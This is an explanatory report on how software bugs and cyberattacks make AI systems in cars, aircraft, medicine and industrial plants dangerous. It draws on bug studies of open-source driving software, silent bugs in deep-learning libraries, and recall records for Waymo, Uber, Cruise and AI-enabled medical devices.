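# Software bugs and cyberattacks as safety risks in AI systems that control safety-critical functions

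## What are the risks, and when is an AI system safety-critical?

AI systems are software, so they can contain programming mistakes and attackers can break into them. Either problem is a nuisance in a program that recommends films, but can injure or kill people in a system that steers a car, guides a surgical robot or controls the pressure in a chemical reactor. Engineers have long experience of writing software for aircraft and spacecraft, where bugs and attacks can also injure or kill. It is less clear how much of that experience applies to AI, because an AI system's behaviour comes partly from training on data, not just from written instructions.

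*Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) lists five risks from AI. The first two are software bugs and cyberattacks, the subjects of this report. The third, which Dietterich and Horvitz call the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, is that a system may follow a careless instruction literally. For example, a self-driving car asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles per hour. The fourth is shared control, because a person who suddenly takes over from a machine may have only a vague idea of what is going on. The fifth is the effect of automation on jobs and wages.

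On bugs, they wanted AI developers to test and validate their systems as carefully as the makers of autopilots do. They saw technical obstacles to guaranteeing that a system built by machine learning behaves properly, and to making it behave well in situations that nobody foresaw. For the second problem, they suggested designs that monitor themselves. On cyberattacks, they wrote that AI algorithms are as vulnerable as any other software and can also be attacked in new ways. An adversary who tampers with the training data, or with the preferences and trade-offs encoded in a system, can change what it does. They wanted confidence that AI systems could survive large-scale attacks before anyone put them in charge of high-stakes decisions, but they did not say how to measure that confidence.

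Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesizing biologically active molecules, and without careful human oversight, "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks." One expert told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that the immediate danger comes from a system's autonomy, meaning how much power it has to act and what limits its behaviour. The expert gave the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. That system was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In a video for Communications of the ACM, the magazine that published his article with Horvitz, Dietterich said that little happens if Siri gets the start time of a film wrong, whereas a surgical robot's mistake can kill the patient.

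The two authors put these risks ahead of losing control of a superintelligent machine partly because society was already coming to rely on computers for high-stakes decisions, whereas they judged the danger from superintelligence to be very small and far off. They saw little progress towards general intelligence, and they thought that an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs ever smarter versions of itself, conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reported a blunter version of Dietterich's view, that self-aware machines bent on exterminating humans are closer to science fiction than to fact.

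Still, Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that self-design might produce significant jumps in ability. They called for deeper study of superintelligence and of any other route to even a temporary loss of control, and for new safety practices if the risk proved significant. AI has since progressed faster than they expected, but the case for fixing bugs and keeping attackers out doesn't depend on slow progress.

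### Which functions count

A safety-critical function is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or severe damage. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military projects, defines the term more strictly, as a function whose failure will directly result in a mishap in one of the two most severe categories. The most severe category includes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The second includes a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.

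The word "directly" matters because a lot of AI only gives advice. A program that flags suspicious scans harms nobody until a doctor acts on a flag or on the lack of one. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) uses a broader definition, which covers any software that contributes to a hazardous condition or helps to control one. The scan program would probably be safety-critical under that definition.

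The broader test looks like the better one for AI, because a human between the AI and the safety-critical function provides some protection, but less than it appears to on paper. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published guidance on industrial plant with other American agencies and those of six other countries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it.

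Four settings account for most of the concern:

- On the road, an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, has to perceive traffic, predict it and brake in time.
- In aviation, software already flies aircraft as an autopilot, and regulators require that the worse the consequences of a failure, the less likely it must be.
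- In medicine, AI helps doctors to pick out the patients at highest risk of complications, and a surgical robot acts on the body itself.
- In industrial control, some controllers run small trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state.

Industrial and hospital settings overlap, and the American Hospital Association (2025) told hospitals that the industrial guidance can also inform their use of AI in energy control and life-safety systems.

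Whether a plant's AI is safety-critical depends on what the AI does. A model that keeps a process in a safe state is critical. The same kind of model can also forecast when a generator will need repair, and in an example from CISA and its partners, the stated risk of that use is replacing equipment too early. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used in the business network, further from the machinery. The agencies want them kept away from safety decisions because they can produce plausible falsehoods.

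Safety engineers usually begin with the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. A car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop is in a hazardous state, even if the obstacle then moves out of the way. Engineers use the severity of the possible harm to derive an integrity level, which determines how rigorously a team must develop the function. Aviation's version is the Development Assurance Level. According to the glossary of ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, engineers set this level by examining the effects of a failure. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe or secure enough for its use. NASA's definition of software assurance includes confidence that the software has no vulnerabilities and that it works as intended.

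### From a fault to an injury

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which people often confuse when they talk about "bugs". A fault is the defect itself, and it can lie dormant until a particular input or combination of circumstances activates it. It then produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error affects what the system visibly does, the result is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites them, never needs the bad value, or has a backup.

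On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes both collisions as slow, with no injuries.

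The fault was a defect in the driving software of all 444 systems that the recall covered. It stayed dormant until a car encountered a pickup being towed at a persistent angle with its rearmost wheels turned. The error was a wrong prediction of where the pickup would go, and the failure was driving into it. The harm depended on the circumstances, and might have been much greater at a higher speed or with a pedestrian nearby.

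Two features of the case are typical of software. Identical copies have identical faults, so the second car was no more likely to avoid a crash than the first. Errors also pass from one component to the next. If one component mispredicts the pickup's path, the component that plans the car's own path receives bad input and may cause a crash even though it works perfectly. Waymo did not report the cause of the wrong prediction, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lay in a trained model or in hand-written code.

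The same example shows the difference between verification and validation, which are easy to confuse. Verification checks a system against its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, while validation checks that the specification meets the real need. In NASA's shorthand, verification shows "you built it right" and validation shows "you built the right thing". If Waymo's specification had not covered pickups towed backwards at an angle, the software could have passed verification and still hit the pickup.

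### The parts of a deployed system

An AI system installed in a car or a plant is an assembly of parts, and the trained model may be a small part of it. Each part can contain a fault, and an attacker has some way of reaching each one.

| Part | What it does | Typical fault | An attacker's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors or text inputs | Measure the surroundings, or take in written requests and documents | Poor calibration, dirt, a dropped signal | Present a doctored scene, signal or text |
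| Learned component | Turns input into labels, predictions or choices | Gaps or mistakes in the training data | Tamper with the training data or replace the model |
| Conventional code | Prepares the input, applies fixed rules, commands brakes or valves | Ordinary programming mistakes | Send data that triggers a flaw in the code |
| Runtime libraries | Run the model and supply common functions | Flaws that came with somebody else's software | Use a known flaw, or plant one at the supplier |
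| Update channel | Delivers new code and new models | A bad release that reaches every unit | Pass off a malicious release as a real one |
| Human operators | Configure, supervise and take over | Wrong settings, a late or mistaken takeover | Deceive them, steal their passwords, or bribe one |

The rows differ mainly in how much access an attacker needs. Anyone at the roadside can put something in front of a camera, but an attacker who wants to replace a model must first gain access to the company or its supplier.

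Software libraries deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Well before the current wave of machine learning, Avižienis and colleagues regarded off-the-shelf components as inevitable and warned that these components may have known faults, unknown faults, and incomplete or wrong specifications. The team that builds an AI product did not write most of these components and may never read their code.

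Waymo repaired its whole fleet through software updates between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, without replacing any parts. An intruder who controlled such an update channel could do damage across an entire fleet.

An AI system's network connections can also create risk. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need internet access to work. CISA and its partners worry that this opens remote paths into equipment, and they recommend that plants push data out to the AI system instead of giving it standing access to the control network.

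### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm that happens without an adversary, while security concerns harm that an adversary causes. The two fields developed separately, with different standards and, to some extent, different people. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as a series of events that results in *unintentional* death, injury or damage, which excludes sabotage.

Bugs and attacks can cause the same harm, and the chain from fault to failure is much the same for both. Avižienis and colleagues describe an attack as a "malicious external fault". It usually needs to exploit a fault inside the system, called a vulnerability. A programming mistake can therefore be both a bug and a vulnerability. For example, code that fails to check the length of its input may crash by accident, or it may let in an intruder.

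Whether a security breach becomes a safety event depends on what the intruder does next. Security specialists distinguish three properties: confidentiality (no unauthorized person reads the data), integrity (nobody improperly alters the system) and availability (the system works when needed). A loss of integrity is the most obvious danger. An intruder who alters a sensor reading, a model or an alarm limit introduces an error that may spread through the system to a valve or a brake. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate AI data, models and deployment software to bypass functional safety measures, which are there to prevent injury.

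The risk from loss of availability is harder to judge because it depends on whether the system can stop safely. A delivery robot that shuts down on the pavement is mostly an inconvenience, but an aircraft cannot safely switch off its controls in flight. Data theft does not injure anyone directly, but the agencies point out that an attacker could use a central store of a plant's operating data to plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

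Safety and security differ most in how they treat probability. Safety engineers rate a risk by how bad the mishap would be and how likely it is, and in the Department of Defense's scheme "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Such estimates suit accidents but not attacks, because attackers deliberately look for weak spots in software. Waymo judged the chance of meeting a pickup towed in that position to be exceptionally low, which is reasonable for ordinary traffic but does not account for someone towing a truck that way on purpose. For deliberate harm, engineers have to ask instead who might want to cause it, what access they would need and how much it would cost them.

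## What kinds of bugs occur in AI software, and how do they become dangerous?

When an AI system goes wrong, the fault can be in the conventional code around the model, the libraries that run it, the pipeline that trained it, or what the model learned, although people tend to blame the trained model. The location affects who can repair the fault and how likely anyone is to notice it. Many faults in AI software leave the program running but make it return wrong answers that look reasonable.

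### Conventional code

A car that uses many neural networks can still rely heavily on hand-specified code. Apollo, an open-source automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses 28 networks, according to research summarized in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Some networks pass their outputs to others, and conventional code discards invalid outputs and compensates for imperfect ones.

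In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. They searched each project's accepted code changes for words such as "fix" and "defect", and two people independently classified each change. This gave them 499 bugs, which they sorted into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components.

Two causes accounted for more than half of the bugs. Developers had implemented an algorithm wrongly in 139 cases (28%), and fixing one of these took 104 lines of code on average. Another 136 bugs (27%) were wrong configurations, but 79 of those only stopped the software from building or installing, so they could not make a car crash.

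The more worrying bugs are the 140 (28%) that directly affected driving, most often the control of the car's speed, trajectory or lane position. The planning component had 135 bugs, while perception, which contains the object-detecting networks, had 83. Testing research had concentrated on object detection, and Garcia and colleagues argued that planning deserved more attention.

Only five bug reports, or 1%, explicitly described a safety or security problem. The low number probably reflects how developers write bug reports more than how dangerous the bugs were. A developer who reports that the car doesn't hold its planned speed may see no need to add that this is unsafe. Garcia and colleagues thought many of the driving bugs were likely to be safety-critical.

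The mix of bugs is different in openpilot, a driver-assistance system that leaves the driver responsible. Tang and colleagues describe a study that found 235 bugs in 1,293 code changes and 694 reported issues. The largest group, 31.48%, involved the interface between openpilot and particular car models, where there are many chances for error because openpilot works with more than 120 models. Another 25.95% involved planning and control, and the rest were in the neural networks, the hardware and the user interface.

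*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers repaired bugs in Apollo and Autoware, using a larger sample of 1,331 fixes (338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware). About 23% of the repairs improved path planning, and about 14% corrected how data passed through the program. At the level of individual statements, developers most often changed a call to another piece of code (24%) or an "if" condition (18%).

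These percentages don't transfer easily between systems. Path planning accounted for 27% of the repairs in Autoware but only 9% in Apollo, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to Autoware's larger planning module. They also studied only fixes that changed a single file, so that each fix would concern one bug. This probably excluded some of the worst bugs, which involve several components.

Other machines that combine software with moving parts have similar problems. Zampetti et al. (2022) built on the Garcia taxonomy to study them, partly because general-purpose lists of software faults may miss faults in sensors and their interfaces.

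### What public code leaves out

All these studies count bugs that somebody noticed and reported publicly. They don't give the number of bugs per mile driven or how many hurt anyone. A higher count may even reflect more careful developers. Apollo had more driving bugs than Autoware in the 2020 study, but Garcia and colleagues warned that Apollo's developers may have looked harder for them.

Even less is known about bugs in commercial systems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that closed-source projects develop software differently and may have different bugs. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) analyses an anonymous survey from 2019 because companies disclose so little about how they build autonomous systems. A robotaxi company may test far more thoroughly than a volunteer project, but outsiders usually can't check.

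*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an AI tool that diagnoses faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, using 12 past incidents. The trucks work at commercial sites, but some of the incidents reported to Volvo's driving-software team come from simulation or test tracks.

In one incident, a truck approached the edge of a ramp with a forbidden drop beyond it. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed. The truck briefly exceeded that speed, which turned off the search, so the software no longer detected the edge. In some repeated runs, the truck drove onto it. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed control, but the fix was to keep the search on when the truck briefly went too fast.

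In another incident, a test of rollover prevention tilted the trailer while its dump body was raised, and a check on the roll angle correctly stopped the job. After a remote restart, the software created a new copy of the check, which reported a safe angle until a short timer ran out. The truck finished dumping within that time, with the trailer still tilted.

In both incidents, a protective function existed but was inactive when it was needed, which could have happened even with a well-trained model. Seegers and colleagues chose the 12 cases for variety, so the cases can't show how common such faults are, but they do show that the faults also occur in commercial systems.

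### Silent bugs in libraries and training

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides library bugs into crash bugs, which stop the program, freeze it or raise an error message, and silent bugs, which produce wrong results without any obvious symptom. A tester has to know the correct result to detect a silent bug. That is often hard with neural networks, because people usually train a network when they can't write down a rule for the right answer.

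A software crash in a moving car can be dangerous, but other software can detect it and start an emergency stop. A silent bug gives the planner a wrong number that looks like a correct one.

PyTorch is a library that developers use to build and run neural networks. Its compiler rewrites a model into faster code that should give the same results. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from one year. The compiler was responsible for 138 of them, and in 57 of those the compiled model silently gave wrong outputs.

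They then analysed 116 such bugs from a two-year period. The most common type, at about 22%, involved operations that overwrite data in place. Two names in a program can refer to the same piece of memory, so changing one also changes the other. If the compiler's record of these shared names is wrong, later steps may use the wrong values. One compiler bug prevented OLMo, a large language model, from training properly.

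Li and colleagues included only bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, so their sample omits silent bugs that nobody noticed. Five existing testing tools together found only about a third of the known ones in a benchmark. Li and colleagues also don't trace any injury to the compiler, although they name medical diagnosis and autonomous driving among the applications at risk.

Other libraries have the same problem. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent-error issues in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run large language models. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of the issues, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests. A testing tool introduced in *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (2026) led to 55 bug reports for PyTorch and a similar library, MindSpore, 18 of which described silent changes to numerical values.

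The training pipeline is the code and data that produce the model. It may never run in the car or the hospital, but its mistakes can end up there inside the model. Three kinds are easy to make:

- Wrong labels teach the model wrong answers. For example, a labelling program might mistake sunlight on a car's bonnet for a painted line, and the driving model would then learn to find lane markings where there are none.
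- Leaked test data makes a model look better than it is. If scans of the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set, the model can score well by recognizing the patient, and a hospital may trust it too much.
- Preprocessing can differ between training and use. Suppose the training code fills the unused border of each picture with grey and the code in the car fills it with black. The car's model then receives pictures unlike any that it trained on.

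*torchtest2* (2026) covers 27 silent bugs from two public collections. A test of the model before training could not have detected 21 of them. Most of those 21 were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop or the data pipeline. In one case, the program shuffled the inputs and their labels separately, so the labels no longer matched. The sample is small, but it's a good reason to test more than the model.

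Some silent bugs are in the model's own code. Developers often use dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and should be off afterwards. *torchtest2* describes a module in which dropout stayed on, so the same input could produce different outputs. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) quotes a developer on another silent bug: "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did".

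A model can also learn the wrong thing even when its code has no bugs. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes systems that developers trained early in the Covid-19 pandemic to detect the disease in chest scans. A commonly used set of scans without Covid-19 came from children, so the systems learned to distinguish adults from children. Such a system could score very well on similar data and then flag healthy adults as infected.

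### A 150-millisecond mistake

A simple example shows how a silent bug can cause a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary van. The camera takes a picture, and the perception software needs 150 milliseconds to find the van and send its position to the planner. The position carries an accurate timestamp, which is 150 milliseconds old when it arrives. In that time the car has moved closer by

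20 m/s × 0.15 s = 3 m.

The planner's code should subtract those 3 metres, but a programmer forgot this step, so the planner treats the old position as current.

The missing subtraction is the fault. It has no effect while the car is parked, because the distance to the van isn't changing. Once the car is moving, the fault produces an error in the planner, whose figure for the gap is 3 metres too large. The resulting failure is that the car brakes too late.

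If the car can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Suppose the planner brakes fully when it calculates a gap of 25 metres. The real gap is then 22 metres, so the car is already in a hazardous state, and it hits the van at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 22), or about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). With a safety margin of 5 metres, the car would have stopped 2 metres from the van, and probably nobody would have noticed the bug.

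A unit test might not catch this bug. A unit test checks one piece of code by itself, with inputs that a programmer has chosen. An obvious test for the planner would place a van 25 metres away, with a timestamp equal to the current time, and check that the planner brakes. The faulty planner would pass because there is no delay to correct. It would also pass any test in which the gap isn't changing.

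A test with a 150-millisecond-old timestamp and a closing speed of 20 metres a second would expose the mistake, because the planner would return a gap of 25 metres instead of the correct 22. However, a programmer has to think about delays to write that test, and one who had done so would probably have remembered the subtraction.

A mistake in the perception software is worse. Suppose this software stamps each position with the time it sends the message instead of the time the camera took the picture. The planner now corrects for the delay properly, but the timestamp makes the delay look close to zero, so the gap is again 3 metres too large. Both components may pass their own unit tests, because their programmers had different ideas of what the timestamp meant. To find this bug, engineers need to test the components together, with realistic delays and a van whose true position they know. The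 delays need to be realistic because an idle computer on a desk might take only 20 milliseconds, which would make the gap wrong by just 40 centimetres.

Chen and colleagues reproduce a real bug of this kind. The code correctly checked whether the latest perception data was too old, but when it was, the code deleted signals from an external source instead of the old perception data. Developers fixed the bug by changing one name on one line.

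### Is a mislearned behaviour a bug?

The missing subtraction is clearly a bug, but it's less clear whether the term applies when a network with correct code and correctly labeled training data fails to detect a pedestrian.

Some researchers are reluctant to call a neural network's wrong answer a bug. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) and *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) both note that no network guarantees perfect accuracy, so a wrong classification doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a method for repairing networks, notes that people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and developers expect some of it. It uses the word "fault" for convenience and leaves the question open. Machine-learning models also typically lack a requirements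 specification, according to *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), and without one it's hard to say what a wrong answer violates.

That last argument is weaker for a whole car than for a network. The car must not run people over, even if nobody wrote a specification for its pedestrian detector. If it hits somebody because the detector missed them, the car has failed, and engineers have to find out which part of the design allowed it.

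Ordinary coding mistakes can also cause wrong answers. Nakajima (2019), in *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, proposed that faults in the training program produce measurable distortions in the trained model. The demonstration used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which are very different from street scenes. But if the hypothesis holds more widely, a team that dismisses every wrong answer as normal inaccuracy will miss some bugs it could have fixed.

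Looking for a pattern in the mistakes seems more useful. Two detectors might each miss 1% of pedestrians, but one misses people at random in single video frames and finds them again in the next frame, while the other misses almost everyone in a wheelchair. It makes sense to call the wheelchair problem a bug because it is specific and repeatable, and it probably has a cause that somebody can find, such as too few wheelchair users in the training data. The random misses are more like sensor noise, which the rest of the car should be able to tolerate.

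The location of a bug affects who has to fix it. A programmer can correct the planner's subtraction, add a test for it and explain exactly what changed. If the bug is in a library, the library's maintainers have to fix it, and a product team may have to work around it in the meantime. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 of the new compiler bugs that Li and colleagues reported, but they had fixed only 10 when the study appeared.

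When a network learns the wrong behaviour, there is no faulty line of code to correct. If a car's detector misses wheelchair users, the data team can retrain it on more pictures of them, but retraining can change the model's response to any input, so it may cause regressions elsewhere. A method like *Arachne* adjusts the network directly, but its users still have to check for the same side effects. The car's engineers can also add a second sensor or a rule in conventional code, or restrict the conditions in which the car may drive itself (its operational design domain) until the detector improves.

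A carmaker may buy its pedestrian detector from another company. If the detector achieves the promised 99% accuracy, the supplier can say that it has delivered a working product, even if most of the pedestrians the detector misses are in wheelchairs. The carmaker then has to pay for the repair or find another way to protect wheelchair users. It helps to require in writing, for example, that the detector find wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians at a given distance. *Machine Learning with Requirements* argues that developers should specify such requirements and verify models against them.

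Requirements were a problem long before modern machine learning. Course slides from Carnegie Mellon University cite a 2007 US National Research Council investigation that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code, and most to poorly understood requirements or usability problems. The figure is old and second-hand, but it suggests that a system can be dangerous even if its code has no bugs.

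## What has gone wrong in service?

Most of what outsiders know about faults in deployed AI comes from recalls. US law requires vehicle makers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Waymo files many of them, partly because it runs thousands of driverless cars, so the number of recalls doesn't show that its software is worse than other companies'. The reports are unusually good evidence of how faults arise in working systems and what happens when a company tries to fix them.

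### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses, which is sensible when a bus is trying to pull out. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the update was in wide use by mid-September. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The existing feature then made the car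 drive past the bus.

This was a regression, a fault that a software change introduces into previously correct behaviour. As with the mistaken timestamp, each part could have passed its own tests. To catch the problem, a test would have had to combine the new predictions with a stopped school bus and run long enough for the car to set off again. Waymo did not report whether it had such a test, or whether the new prediction method was a learned component.

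The first known event was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often than before, and traced the cause. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent repair outside the normal release schedule. It reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, so eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last repair. Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software.

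The regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation in October, before the hotfix, after a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then steered around the front of it and down its left side, close to students getting off. Waymo has pointed out that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance kept working throughout. This probably reduced the danger, but any driver has very little time to brake when a child steps out from behind a bus.

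### What happened after the fix

Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It told NHTSA about five more incidents in November and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would comply, citing the 19 incidents the district had documented. Waymo declined to suspend service. By mid-January the district had counted 24 incidents, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

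Some of the November incidents may have happened while the hotfix was still rolling out, but the January ones did not. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one of them. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

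On that occasion, the software recognized that it might be facing a school bus and stopped. The person assisting it made the mistake, so the car would have passed the bus even if the hotfix had worked perfectly. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, a formal review of whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date when Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one incident documented in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

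Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it.

The monthly rate of incidents may have fallen after the fix even if, as the regulator says, most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, whereas the period after the fix lasted almost a year. For example, if there were 12 incidents in those two months and 20 in the next ten months of school, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from six to two. Bot Mutiny notes that the regulator has kept the total confidential, so nobody outside can do this calculation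 with the real figures. The fix did not stop Waymo cars from passing school buses, and at least one of the later cases had a different cause.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway case is more worrying because the same dangerous behaviour came back after two rounds of repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April 2026, one on the 11th and five on the 19th, when cars drove past signs that closed the entry ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the fleet better identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

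Waymo gave two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, so a car might enter a closed lane to avoid one of them. Failing to detect a zone and misjudging which hazard matters more need different repairs, and Waymo's update addressed both. The update also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the new software.

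*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, based on the recall documents, that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A day after three cars drove into an active construction zone, another tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to workers in construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country.

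On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The other concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that fault on 6 November.

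Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, counting both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions an early report of 3,871. The summer's freeway recall covered exactly that number, so the early figure probably came from the older filing, and 4,488 is the better figure.

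It isn't clear whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as the spring ones. The June update may have fixed the faults Waymo knew about but left others that cause the same kind of incident. Closed lanes can look very different between sites, depending on the cones, signs, lighting and parked trucks, so a fix based on 13 examples may handle those 13 but fail on a new arrangement.

Sometimes the only quick remedy for a software fault is to keep the system out of the conditions that trigger it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*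 (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with the fault. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

### Two older cases

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 accident report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

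The software calculated that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one more second before responding. Uber's engineers had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. A programmer would still consider the lost tracking history a serious fault.

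In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and published it in January 2024. The review found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which it responded to by moving out of traffic. If it had classified the collision correctly, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this response.

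Pulling over after a minor scrape, moving aside for a bus and ignoring a false alarm are all reasonable behaviours. In each of these cases, the rule behind the behaviour received a wrong input or was applied in a situation its designers hadn't considered. The sensors had usually picked up the danger. The cars had detected Herzberg and the flood, and some had already stopped for the school bus. This fits Garcia and colleagues' finding that Apollo and Autoware had more bugs in planning than in perception, although a handful of well-known cases can't establish how common each kind of fault is.

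### Recalls in medicine

Medicine has nothing as detailed as the Waymo reports, but recalls of AI-enabled devices have been counted. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), published in JAMA Health Forum, looked at 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had been the subject of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by a delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

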